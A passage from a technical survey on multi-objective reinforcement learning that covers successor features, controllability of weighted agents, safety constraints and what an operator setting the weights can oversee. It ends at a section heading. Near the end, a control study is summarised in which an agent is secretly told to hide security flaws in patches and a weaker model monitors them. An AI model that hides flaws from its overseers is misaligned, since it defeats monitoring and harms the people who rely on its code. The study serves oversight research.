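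2. Look for impossible predictions. With γ = 0.95, a feature that always lies between 0 and 1 must have a successor feature between 0 and 20. Predicted visits must not be negative and should add up to 20. The limits from constrained GPI provide another test.
3. Compare the actions that the agent would choose with those recorded in similar states. If the data contains nothing like them, a high predicted value is weak evidence that they are good.
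4. Run the base policies in a simulator or a safe area, and compare the measured feature totals with ψ. Because ψ contains no weights, the same runs test the predictions for many commands. Some runs should begin with an action that the base policy would not choose, since GPI relies on those predictions too.
5. Try the new command under supervision and compare the composed return with the highest value that GPI predicted at the start. If the predictions are right, the average return should be at least that high. A clear shortfall over repeated trials points to bad predictions, changed dynamics or missing information. With γ = 0.95, a trial of 100 steps is long enough, because everything after that makes up less than 1% of the total discount weight.

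## Whether behaviour follows the weights

An operator who raises the weight on smooth movement expects the robot to move more smoothly, keep following its route and otherwise behave much as before. An agent can earn a high return without meeting all of these expectations, so evaluations need to measure controllability separately.

### Four things to measure

Controllability has four parts:

- *Response* is how much a feature's total changes when its weight changes.
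- *Direction* is whether a higher weight leads to more of the feature.
- *Leakage* is unintended change in the other objectives.
- *Preservation of the main task* is whether the agent still does its job, such as walking at the commanded speed without falling.

In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure all four by moving one weight through 15 evenly spaced values from 0.05 to 0.95 while the other adjustable weights shrink in proportion. They scale every feature from 0 to 1. Suppose smoothness rises from 0.40 to 0.85 over this sweep. The response is the slope, 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5. If arm swing falls by 0.18 and foot clearance rises by 0.09, their slopes are −0.2 and 0.1. Leakage is the average absolute value of these two slopes, 0.15. *Selectivity* is response divided by leakage, here 3.3.

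To measure direction, they take every pair of points in the sweep and calculate the fraction in which the higher weight produced more of the feature. This *rank accuracy* is about 0.5 if the results vary at random. De las Heras Molins and colleagues instead use Spearman's rank correlation, which correlates the ranks of the weights with the ranks of the results. If weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 give totals of 2, 1, 3 and 4, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the rank accuracy is 0.83. The rank correlation is 0.8. Both measures ignore the size of the differences, so totals of 3.001, 3.002, 3.003 and 3.004 would get a perfect score even though no operator could see the difference.

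The average slope also doesn't reflect what happens between the first and last points of the sweep. Because the points are evenly spaced, it equals the total change from first to last, divided by 0.9. A feature that dips halfway through and then recovers has the same response as one that rises steadily between the same two values, and a side effect that appears only in the middle counts as no leakage.

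Leakage measured this way also includes changes that the user requested. When the weights add up to 1, a higher weight on smoothness means a lower weight on arm swing, so the user has asked for some loss of arm swing. At the two junctions, an optimal agent drops from 10 units of good B to 7 when the weight on A rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The ideal leakage is not zero, and the measure is most useful for comparing agents on the same features.

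### What optimal behaviour guarantees

If an agent is exactly optimal for every choice of weights, raising one weight while the others stay fixed can never reduce that feature's total. The proof takes a few lines. Let w be the old weights and w′ the new ones, which differ only in that the weight on feature 1 is higher by δ. Let ψ and ψ′ be the lists of expected discounted feature totals, from the same starting state, under a policy that is optimal for w and one that is optimal for w′. Then

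w·ψ ≥ w·ψ′
w′·ψ′ ≥ w′·ψ

The top line holds because no policy does better than the old one under the old weights, and the bottom line because no policy does better than the new one under the new weights. Adding the two lines and collecting terms gives

(w′ − w)·(ψ′ − ψ) ≥ 0

Only the weight on feature 1 has changed, so the left-hand side is δ times the change in feature 1's total. Since δ is positive, the total cannot decrease.

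However, the total may stay the same. At the two junctions, an operator can raise the weight on A from 0.35 to 0.65 and see no difference, because the exit with 7 units of each good is best across that range. The result also covers only the discounted total over the whole run, so the agent may show less of the feature at particular moments.

Trained agents are only approximately optimal. If each policy's return is within ε of the best return for its own weights, the same steps show that raising feature 1's weight by δ can reduce that feature's total by as much as 2ε/δ. The guarantee is therefore weaker for smaller adjustments. With ε = 0.05, raising the weight by 0.5 can reduce the total by at most 0.2, but raising it by 0.1 can reduce it by up to 1.

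Many systems require the weights to add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others. The guarantee still holds if the others all shrink by the same factor, because only the ratios between weights matter. For example, going from (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) has the same effect as going to (0.8, 0.4, 0.4), which raises only the first weight. With two non-negative weights, only one other weight can shrink, so the guarantee always holds.

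With three or more weights, the operator can also shift weight among the other weights, and then the guarantee fails. Suppose an agent can leave with either 5 units of good A and 5 of B, or 3 of A and 10 of C.

| Weights on A, B and C | 5 A and 5 B | 3 A and 10 C |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 6.2 |

If the weight on A rises from 0.3 to 0.4 but the user now cares far more about C, an optimal agent might bring back 3 units of A instead of 5. A test that compares arbitrary weights can therefore give a perfect agent a rank correlation below 1 between the weight on A and the amount of A it brings back.

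Such reversals have a limit. Averaging the inequality over all pairs of commands shows that the covariances between each weight and its own feature total must add up to zero or more. A covariance is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. An optimal agent can therefore have a negative covariance for one feature, but not for all of them.

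### Why GPI can go the wrong way

An agent that uses GPI is not always optimal, so the proof does not apply to it. Suppose an agent can leave junction 1 with 5 units of A or go on to junction 2, where it can leave with 8 units of B or with 7 units each of A and B. It has learned only the best policy for B, which is to go on and take the 8 units.

| Action | Goods if the B policy takes over afterwards | Value under (1, 1) | Value under (2, 1) |
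|---|---|---|---|
| Junction 1: leave with A | (5, 0) | 5 | 10 |
| Junction 1: go on | (0, 8) | 8 | 8 |
| Junction 2: leave with B | (0, 8) | 8 | 8 |
| Junction 2: leave with both | (7, 7) | 14 | 21 |

With weights of (1, 1), the agent goes on and then takes 7 units of each good. If the user doubles the weight on A, the agent leaves at once with 5 units of A. The user gets less A after asking for more, even though every prediction in the table is correct. The GPI theorem still holds, because the agent earns 10 under the new weights and its base policy would earn 8. The theorem compares total returns and does not constrain individual features.

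If the base policies form a convex coverage set, generalised policy improvement (GPI) is optimal and behaviour is again guaranteed to follow the weights. With fewer policies, an operator has to test whether changing a weight shifts behaviour in the intended direction.

### Preference-conditioned policies

Most research on controllability concerns preference-conditioned policies, in which one network receives the weights along with the state. De las Heras Molins and colleagues trained theirs with an extension of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Training repeats four steps:

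1. Draw random weights at the start of an episode and give them to the network.
2. Let the agent act, and record every reward feature separately.
3. For each feature, estimate the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it turned out than a second network, the critic, had predicted.
4. Multiply the advantages by the weights, add them up, and make actions with a positive sum more likely.

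Under GPI, the agent multiplies its stored predictions by the weights at every step, so new weights enter the calculation directly. In a preference-conditioned policy, the weights are additional inputs, and the network has to learn to use them. If one behaviour earns a fairly good return under most weights, the network may learn it and hardly respond to the weights.

The conditioned policy trains on mixtures, so it can learn to go on to the exit with both goods, and its computation does not grow with the number of commands. But the GPI theorem does not apply to it. When scored under the weights (0.5, 0.5), it may get less reward if it is given those weights than if it is given (0.6, 0.4). An operator can check for this by also running the policy with neighbouring weights and scoring every run under the intended weights.

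The two approaches can also be combined. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, trained one conditioned policy for a simulated truck and used a method based on GPI to choose which weights to train it on. Like SFOLS, the method estimates the possible gain at each corner weight. PPO does not supply the action values that GPI needs, so they used the highest probability that any learned policy gives to an action instead. This is a heuristic, because the probability measures how often a policy takes an action rather than how much reward the action earns.

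The truck's three objectives were safety (which included arriving), driver cost and energy cost, all in euros. On an empty road, the policies that always arrived came close to the costs the researchers had calculated for driving at a constant speed. Other settings failed at the main task, some because they made the truck drive so slowly that it ran out of time. The researchers excluded every setting that led to a collision from their comparison of costs, because a truck that crashes early uses little energy and little of the driver's time, and so would appear to save money.

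### High scores for agents that disregard the weights

Two common scores for agents with several objectives are hypervolume and expected utility. *Hypervolume* is the size of the region of possible results that the agent's results match or beat. *Expected utility* is the average value of the agent's best result for each of many choices of weights. Neither score depends on which weights produced which result. Suppose an agent collects 10 units of B whenever the user wants only A, and 10 units of A whenever the user wants only B. It earns 0 each time, but its expected utility for these two commands is a perfect 10.

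De las Heras Molins and colleagues compared three kinds of agent in three games. One was an ordinary PPO agent with a single reward. Another trained on several rewards under varying weights but did not receive the weights as input. The third did receive them and was the only one that could respond to a command.

| Game and score | Ordinary PPO | Several rewards, no weights as input | Weights as input |
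|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA, hypervolume | 1.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| MOBA, expected utility | 2.31 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| Snake, hypervolume | 1.17 | 0.31 | 1.02 |
| Snake, expected utility | 1.99 | 1.76 | 1.97 |
| Tetris, hypervolume | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Tetris, expected utility | 5.68 | 5.71 | 5.82 |

In Snake and MOBA (a multiplayer online battle arena game, in which two teams try to destroy each other's base), the ordinary agent ranked first on both scores, mainly because it played better. Conditioning on the weights made the results more varied but somewhat lowered peak performance.

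The researchers then gave the conditioned agent 30 evenly spaced choices of weights and calculated, for each objective, the rank correlation between its weight and the agent's behaviour. In Tetris, the correlations were 0.874 for clearing several lines at once, 0.733 for dropping pieces quickly and 0.695 for rotating them. In MOBA, they were 0.737 for gaining experience, 0.520 for staying alive and only 0.056 for destroying towers. In Snake, the correlation was 0.959 for avoiding death and −0.160 for eating food, though the latter could be chance. It was −0.655 for eating the remains of other snakes, which means that raising that weight tended to make the snake eat fewer remains.

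De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem with the design of the rewards, and the sizes of the rewards support this. The penalty for death is 1, while the reward is 0.1 for food and 0.01 for remains, so with equal weights one death cancels out eating remains a hundred times. Unless the weight on remains is far above the others, raising it may do little except take weight away from staying alive and finding food. When all three weights vary, even an optimal agent could do worse on one objective as its weight rises, so the negative correlation does not prove that training failed. Either way, a player can't rely on raising the weight on remains to make the snake eat more of them.

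These figures are probably better than a typical run would produce. The team trained 30 agents of each kind for every game and reported only the best runs, which they chose by game performance and by return under equal weights. How well a typical run follows its weights is unknown.

The Tetris agent also adapted when the weights changed mid-game. For 500 steps the weights rewarded quick drops and cleared lines equally, then they rewarded only rotation. The agent began rotating pieces much more often, after a short lag that the researchers attribute to the network's memory.

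### Five walking styles

Huang and colleagues asked whether the way training combines the objectives affects how well a robot follows its weights. They trained a simulated G1 humanoid to walk in a given direction at a given speed. The reward for this task had a fixed weight of 0.3, and five adjustable weights, which added up to 1, covered saving energy, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. The team compared four methods:

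- *Reward level*: training adds up the weighted rewards first, and one critic predicts the sum.
- *Advantage level*: each reward has its own critic, and training adds up the weighted advantages.
- *Loss level*: training applies PPO's limit on the size of updates to each objective separately, and only then adds the results.
- *PCGrad*: this works like the loss level, but where the updates for two objectives conflict, it removes the conflicting part.

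They trained three robots with each method, for 1.2 billion steps each. The averages were as follows.

| Measure | Reward level | Advantage level | Loss level | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.316 | 0.109 | 0.103 | 0.104 |
| Response | 0.454 | 0.232 | 0.225 | 0.233 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.847 | 0.811 | 0.792 | 0.800 |
| Leakage | 0.285 | 0.108 | 0.112 | 0.114 |
| Selectivity | 1.61 | 2.16 | 2.04 | 2.07 |
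| Main-task score | 0.761 | 0.409 | 0.414 | 0.393 |
| Falls | 7.4% | 8.0% | 7.9% | 8.4% |

Combining the rewards early gave the widest range of behaviour and about twice the response, but also more than twice the leakage. Huang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between range and precision. But the more precise robots did only about half as well at the main task, so choosing a method by selectivity alone would produce a robot that goes in the requested direction but walks badly.

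Some weights also barely worked, which the averages don't show. With advantage-level training, the response to the smoothness weight was 0.009, and its rank accuracy of 0.53 was close to chance. With reward-level training, the same weight had a response of 0.165 but a leakage of 0.375, so raising it changed the other styles more than it changed smoothness. The energy weight had the same problem.

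It is unclear why the methods differ so much. The researchers hypothesize that summing the rewards early leaves nothing later in training to prevent one objective from dominating the others. But a fixed policy's values add up in the same way as its rewards, so with perfect critics, reward-level and advantage-level training would produce the same updates. The gap presumably comes from errors in the critics or other details of training, which may vary between systems.

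Results from a second simulator, MimicKit, support the same conclusion. The team used it to train a different humanoid, with 28 motorised joints, to walk or run at 0.5 to 2 metres per second.

| Measure in MimicKit | Reward level | Advantage level | Loss level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.238 | 0.298 | 0.290 |
| Response | 0.510 | 0.485 | 0.500 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.924 | 0.937 | 0.937 |
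| Leakage | 0.402 | 0.350 | 0.352 |
| Selectivity | 1.27 | 1.39 | 1.42 |
| Main-task score | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.858 |

The methods that combine the objectives late now have the advantage in range, and the large differences in response and task performance are gone. Late combination again has lower leakage and higher selectivity, as it did in the first simulator. This was also true when the MimicKit humanoid had to respond to changing directions.

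Even an optimal robot might not reach a rank accuracy of 1 in these sweeps, because the weight on the main task stays fixed while the other style weights shrink. Suppose one gait scores 0 on the task, 0.5 on arm swing and 0.5 on smoothness, and another scores 1, 0.45 and 0. With weights of 0.3 on the task, 0.4 on arm swing and 0.6 on smoothness, the first gait is worth 0.50 and the second 0.48. If the weight on arm swing rises to 0.6 and the weight on smoothness falls to 0.4, the first gait is still worth 0.50 but the second is worth 0.57, so the robot changes gait and swings its arms slightly less, even though arm swing now has more weight.

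A preliminary test in a driving simulator, with nine adjustable weights, gave much weaker results. The best response was 0.026, with a leakage of 0.025, whereas the humanoids in MimicKit reached a response of about 0.5. With the other two methods, leakage was more than seven times the response. Huang and colleagues see a broadly similar pattern across methods, but a driver who adjusted these weights would hardly notice the effect.

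### Bus priority at traffic lights

Traffic signals that favour buses illustrate what controllability means for an operator. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority*, Adam and Schmidtner (2026) trained a separate controller for each of 13 simulated intersections. Every four seconds, the controller requests the next green light, subject to minimum and maximum green times. The operator sets a weight between 0 and 1 on bus delay. The remaining weight applies to the delay of all vehicles, with an extra penalty for very long waits.

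The table gives average delays in seconds at an intersection in New York and one in Chicago. The last column covers the 10% of other vehicles with the longest delays.

| Intersection and weight on buses | Buses | Other vehicles | Worst-delayed 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 0.3 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 57.9 |
| New York, 0.5 | 14.0 | 10.9 | 60.1 |
| New York, 0.7 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 61.5 |
| Chicago, 0.3 | 36.4 | 57.4 | 165.0 |
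| Chicago, 0.5 | 30.7 | 58.3 | 173.7 |
| Chicago, 0.7 | 32.9 | 65.3 | 198.0 |

In New York, each increase in the weight speeds up the buses and slightly slows everyone else. At all three settings, both groups wait less than they do under the best fixed timetable for the lights, which gives each group an average wait of 23.2 seconds.

In Chicago, raising the bus weight from 0.5 to 0.7 makes other vehicles wait 7 seconds longer and the worst-delayed ones 24 seconds longer, while the average bus delay rises by 2.2 seconds. That rise could be noise, because bus delays varied by 7 or 8 seconds between test runs. With only two weights, raising the bus weight could not make an optimal controller increase the bus delay measured in training. A real rise would therefore point to imperfect training or to the difference between that measure and the average delay per bus.

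Bus delay also varied unevenly across controllers that were each trained for a single fixed weight. In New York, the controllers for weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 had bus delays of 17.0, 13.4 and 14.4 seconds. Uneven responses are therefore not limited to conditioned policies, and can arise whenever separate training runs miss the optimum by different amounts.

Results were much worse at another Chicago intersection, even though Adam and Schmidtner had tuned their training method on it. Depending on the weight, buses waited between 52 and 155 seconds on average, compared with 73 under fixed timing, and the controller beat fixed timing for both groups at only about one of the eleven settings. They found that results tended to be worse at intersections with more signal phases, although 13 sites are too few to establish this. They advise treating the weight as a "bounded knob", keeping to moderate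 settings and reserving high bus priority for exceptional cases.

### Language models and image generators

Some generative models accept reward weights similarly. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put them in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train most on the weights that the model currently handles worst. Asked which animals one can hunt for fun, their model gave a list at full weight on helpfulness, added advice about laws and licences at equal weights, and refused at full weight on harmlessness. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, tested direction at eleven settings for each of two pairs of objectives, and the order of the results matched the order of the weights perfectly. A rival method that blends separately trained models had rank correlations of 1.00 and 0.96, so direction alone hardly separates the methods. For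 images and video, Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026), in *ParetoSlider*, let the user slide between styles such as photorealism and sketch, and report finer control when training combines the objectives late. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) instead combines existing single-objective image generators as they produce a picture, which is closer to reusing stored policies. Leakage also affects requests in ordinary words. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) found severe side effects in every language model it tested when prompts asked for changes to properties such as reading difficulty or formality. Another difficulty is that the scores usually come from other models. When Lee and colleagues rescored existing answers with reward models that had played no part in training, their own method stayed ahead, but the results of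 one competing method collapsed because its answers had followed the weights only as the original reward models measured them.

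## Weights compared with safety constraints

Even an agent that follows its weights perfectly may take more risks than its operator wants, because a weight on safety lets the agent cause harm whenever it gains enough in return. A constraint instead limits harm regardless of how much the agent could gain by exceeding the limit.

### Prices and limits

Suppose a delivery robot can take a risky route with a reward of 10 and a 1% chance of a collision, or a safe route with a reward of 9. If a collision carries a penalty of P, the risky route is worth 10 − 0.01P on average, so the robot takes it if P is below 100. With a penalty of 150, the risky route is worth 8.5 and the robot takes the safe one.

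If deliveries are running late and the operator doubles the weight on the task, the risky route becomes worth 20 − 1.5 = 18.5 and the safe one 18. The robot switches to the risky route, although the weight on collisions is unchanged. The collision penalty would now have to exceed 200 to prevent this. Even an optimal agent shows this leakage. A limit of "at most a 0.5% chance of collision" would rule out the risky route under any task weight.

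The problem gets worse if the weights must add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.4 on deliveries, 0.4 on safety and 0.2 on saving energy, and a collision counts as −150 on the safety feature. A collision then lowers the total reward as much as using 300 units of energy. If the operator raises the energy weight to 0.6, the equivalent would be 100 units if the other weights could stay fixed. Because they have to shrink to 0.2 each, it is only 50, and the robot will accept a 1% chance of collision to save slightly more than half a unit of energy.

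A designer can set a minimum relative penalty for collisions by keeping safety outside the adjustable weights, as Mousa and colleagues did for their robot's footing and posture. With a fixed safety weight of 0.4 and other weights that add up to 1, a collision always counts as much as at least 60 units of any other feature.

A weight of zero only makes the robot indifferent to collisions, so an operator who wants to prohibit them needs a very large penalty. If the robot could gain 1 unit of reward by accepting a one-in-a-million risk of collision, the penalty must exceed a million units to deter it. With that penalty, a route with a risk of one in 100,000 lowers the expected reward by more than 10 units, and a robot that has no safer route may stay still. Such a large weight also magnifies any error in the predicted number of collisions.

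### Limits that no fixed penalty can reproduce

Suppose there is also a middle route, worth 9.3 with a 0.5% chance of collision. It is the best single route if the chance of collision is limited to 0.5%. But it beats the safe route only if the penalty is below 60, and it beats the risky route only if the penalty is above 140, so no penalty makes the robot choose it. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives a similar example in which every penalty leads either to a solution that breaks the limit or to one that is stricter than necessary and performs worse.

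A robot that tosses a coin before each trip to choose between the risky and safe routes does better still, averaging a value of 9.5 and a collision risk of 0.5%. Weights do not reliably produce this behaviour either, because both routes and every mixture of them tie at a penalty of exactly 100.

### Constrained problems and the Lagrangian method

A Markov decision process formally describes a task's states, actions, dynamics and rewards. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a second signal, c, and a threshold, τ. The agent must earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected discounted total of c at or above τ. For example, c can be 1 in safe places and 0 elsewhere. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, an agent that is always safe collects a total of 20, so a threshold of 19 lets it spend 5% of its discounted time in unsafe places. This limit applies to the average over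 many runs, so the agent can spend much more than 5% in unsafe places on a single run.

The Lagrangian method turns the limit back into a price, but it calculates the price instead of asking the operator for it. It scores each policy as

reward total + λ × (safety total − τ)

where λ, the *multiplier*, is zero or more. For the delivery robot, this becomes the value of the route minus λ × (collision risk − 0.005).

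| λ | Risky route | Middle route | Safe route | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.3 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 200 | 9 | 9.3 | 10 | 10 |

The right multiplier, here 100, minimizes the highest score. This minimum, 9.5, is also the best average value the robot can achieve within the limit, by mixing the risky and safe routes. If the operator doubles the task weight, the same calculation gives a multiplier of 200, so the penalty for a collision rises in proportion to the task weight.

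An algorithm can find the multiplier λ by trial. It starts λ at zero, finds the best policy, then raises λ if that policy breaks the limit or lowers it if the policy is below the limit. This works only if some policy meets the limit, a requirement known as Slater's condition. If every route had a 1% risk, λ would rise forever.

### Constraints with successor features

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, write both the reward and the safety signal as weighted sums of the same features. One set of successor features then predicts both totals. Before the new task arrives, the agent learns policies for several earlier tasks, each with its own constraint, and stores their successor features. For the new task it needs the reward weights, the safety weights and a multiplier. It can learn the weights from the rewards and costs it observes.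 It then applies GPI to

ψᵢ·(reward weights) + λ × ψᵢ·(safety weights)

Finding the exact multiplier λ would require training on the new task, which the method is meant to avoid, so Feng and colleagues estimate it from the stored policies alone. The algorithm predicts each policy's reward and safety totals under the new task, picks the policy with the best combined score, adjusts λ according to whether that policy meets the limit, and repeats. (The published formula for adjusting λ uses the reward total, but the derivation requires the safety total.) With suitable step sizes, λ converges to the right value for mixtures of the stored policies if at least one mixture meets the limit. Because the best multiplier depends on the current state, the agent repeats the estimate as it acts.

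Their main theorem extends the GPI bound to account for errors in the multiplier. With γ = 0.95, an error of 1 in λ can add 40 to the bound. However, the theorem applies to the combined score and does not guarantee that the agent stays within the limit. In the table above, the risky route has the best possible score at λ = 100 and still breaks the limit. The agent also picks a single action in each state, so it can't choose randomly between the two routes. Feng and colleagues leave random policies with a similar guarantee as an open problem.

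They tested the method in a four-room world with traps, on a simulated arm with unsafe regions, and on a simulated robot that earned rewards for touching buttons, one of them inside a trap. It generally had the fewest failures among the methods that reuse earlier policies, including ordinary successor features with the cost added to the reward. Two constrained methods that learned each task from scratch did much worse. Tightening the threshold reduced failures, as expected. Many of the remaining failures came from exploration, since the agent in the four-room world took a random action 12% of the time. When the team switched exploration off after the 64th of 128 tasks, failures almost stopped.

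In the four rooms, the estimated multiplier also led to fewer failures than fixed multipliers of 0 and 1. This supports adjusting the multiplier, but the team reports only those two fixed values, and a carefully tuned one might have done as well. The agent also trained for 20,000 steps on each task there, so these results do not show how safely it would act on a new command without further learning.

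### Penalizing variance

A weighted sum considers only averages. If the collision penalty is 50, the risky route is worth 9.5 on average and beats the safe route's certain 9, but one trip in a hundred returns −40. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, have the agent maximize the *entropic utility* of its return R instead:

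U(R) = (1/β) × log E[e^(βR)] ≈ average of R + (β/2) × variance of R

A negative β makes the agent avoid risk. The variance of the risky route is 0.01 × 0.99 × 50² = 24.75. With β = −0.1, its approximate score is 9.5 − 1.24 = 8.26, so the robot takes the safe route.

To calculate the variance for new weights, the agent stores how much the total of each feature varies and how the totals vary together, in a table Σ called the covariance matrix. The approximate score of an action is then

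ψ·w + (β/2) × (w·Σw)

This can be updated for a new command as quickly as an ordinary action value. Gimelfarb and colleagues prove that if the agent evaluates the stored policies by entropic utility, GPI keeps its guarantee under that measure, apart from a loss that grows with the evaluation error. In a small grid with traps, GPI found the best cautious route when it evaluated two stored policies by entropic utility, but missed it when it evaluated them by their average returns, even though both had been trained to avoid risk.

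With the variance term, the overall size of the weights affects how cautious the agent is, whereas under ordinary GPI only their proportions matter. If the operator scales all the weights down to 30% of their size, the average shrinks to 30% but the variance shrinks to 9%. The risky route then scores 2.74 and the safe one 2.7, so the robot takes the risky route.

The approximation is also least accurate for rare, large losses. With β = −0.03, it gives the risky route a utility of 9.13, compared with 9 for the safe route, so the robot would take the risky one. But the risky route's exact entropic utility is 8.86, which is lower than the safe route's.

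In the four-room test, each step on a trap had a 5% chance of ending the episode with a penalty of 2. Over 128 tasks, the risk-aware agent's failures gradually declined, while those of an agent using ordinary successor features rose slightly. The risk-aware agent collected less reward because some objects lay in the dangerous rooms. On a simulated arm, it failed considerably less often on targets it had not trained for, and it often hovered near dangerous targets instead of reaching them. For the arm, the team estimated each feature's variation separately and ignored how the features vary together.

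Variance is an imperfect measure of danger because unusually good outcomes also increase it. When Feng and colleagues added objects that gave a reward only 5% of the time, the risk-aware agent left them alone, while the constrained agent collected them. A robot that breaks a vase on every trip has no variance in broken vases, so only the ordinary weight discourages it. When the danger was random, as in the original tests, the two methods were about equally safe.

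### Calibrated conservatism

The right price for risk can also change while an agent is working. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it from observed harm. At each step, an agent proposes several actions and scores their usefulness, U. One option is always a safe default, such as waiting. Several *overseers* also score every action. They can be value functions for other goals, as in the earlier method called attainable utility preservation, or weaker language models. The penalty, Δ, is the sum over all overseers of the absolute difference between the score for an action and the score for the default. The system picks the action with the highest

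U − λΔ

Suppose waiting has U = 0, a shortcut has U = 5 and Δ = 2, and the long way round has U = 4 and Δ = 0.5. At λ = 0 the robot takes the shortcut, at λ = 1 it goes the long way, and from λ = 8 upwards it waits.

After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1 (fully harmful), and changes λ by η × (loss − α), where α is the rate of harm the user will accept and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions undo the effect of one fully harmful action.

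Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions

average loss ≤ α + ((λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1)/n

where λ_safe is the level at which the system always chooses the default, 8 in the example. The proof rests on simple bookkeeping. The total change in λ equals η times the total loss in excess of α per action. Above λ_safe, the default causes no loss and λ can only fall, so λ never exceeds λ_safe + η. This caps the excess loss. Starting from λ = 0, the example has a bound of about 14% after 300 actions and 5.3% after 10,000.

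The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. But it assumes that the default is always harmless, that the system observes the true loss after every action, and that every other action has a penalty above zero. If all the overseers score a harmful action the same as the default, no value of λ will stop it. Delayed feedback slows the convergence, and feedback that consistently understates harm can leave the true rate above the target.

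Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three candidate patches for each problem. Half the time, on average, they secretly instructed the agent to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the patches in ten calls, each with only four random files for context. The default was the patch written with the least effort, which never contained a planted flaw.

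| Method | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Calibrated, α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of harm stayed close to the target, but the overseers added little. A system that ignored them and chose at random between the default and the unsupervised choice, keeping flawed patches at 5% overall, would solve about 13.5% of the problems. The calibrated system solved 14.3%, which is only two or three more problems out of 300.

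In a text-based game with moral choices, setting a target of 10% reduced the violation rate from 30.0% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward. In a grid world where the danger rises and falls with the seasons, the calibrated agent earned a reward of 70 and an agent with a fixed λ earned 62, at nearly equal rates of harm (22.9% and 22.5%). In one winter comparison, the calibrated agent visited 36 squares, compared with 19 for the fixed one, but also did more harm.

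The method limits how often harm occurs, and it learns from harm that has already happened. After a long safe period, it becomes steadily less cautious until something goes wrong. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this makes it poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

### When weights are the better choice

Weights are simpler than any of these methods because the agent needs no multiplier, record of past harm or harmless default. They also suit the many preferences that are trade-offs. An operator who wants to save energy, for example, usually has no particular limit in mind and would use more for a much faster delivery. A strict 0.5% limit on risk rules out a route with a 0.51% risk, even if the parcel contains urgently needed medicine.

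Limits can also be hard to choose. Feng and colleagues set their threshold at −0.000005 in the four rooms and −0.1 for the arm, values that few operators could interpret. A limit, like a weight, also cannot account for a danger that no feature measures.

With weights, the agent can also always choose an action. Suppose ice raises the collision risk to at least 2% on every route while the robot is out on a delivery. With a penalty of 150, the robot still compares the routes and takes the best one. Under a limit of 0.5%, no route is allowed, and the designer needs a separate rule for what the robot does next. Overman and Bayati avoided this problem in their text-based games by counting only the violations beyond the fewest possible in each situation. An agent can always meet a limit on avoidable harm, even when every available action causes some harm.

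## What a person who sets the weights can oversee

A person who can change an agent's weights while it works seems to be in control of it. The argument for this has five premises:

1. The reward features include what the person cares about.
2. The person can foresee what the weights will do.
3. The forecasts that the person sees are accurate.
4. The person, and not a learned player, sets the weights.
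5. The command did not come from a search for the highest score on a flawed measure.

The argument also assumes that the agent's behaviour follows the weights. De las Heras Molins and colleagues showed that the usual scores for such agents do not test this. If all these assumptions hold, the person who sets the weights decides how the agent trades one aim against another.

### What weights give an overseer

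Even where some of the premises fail, weights let an overseer correct an agent without retraining it. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested a mobile robot with adjustable weights in a home kitchen. Over five runs, an instruction to keep away from people raised the robot's average distance to them from 1.42 to 2.01 metres.

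The overseer can also go back to the old weights immediately, but this does not undo what has already happened. For example, a broken parcel stays broken, and a robot that has gone through a one-way door stays on the far side.

Weights also express trade-offs between named objectives. If a robot has an accident, an investigator who finds a weight of 0.7 on speed and 0.1 on distance from people knows which priorities the robot had at the time. The simulated car in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) has driving styles that a passenger would recognise, such as comfort and aggressiveness, and the designers kept these separate from the core driving task.

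With successor features, an overseer can also see a forecast for each feature before the agent moves. Suppose the weights are 1 on deliveries and −1 on breakages. A plan with five deliveries and no breakages is worth 5, and so is a plan with eight deliveries and three breakages. The overseer can distinguish these plans by their separate forecasts but not by their totals.

### Harm that no feature measures

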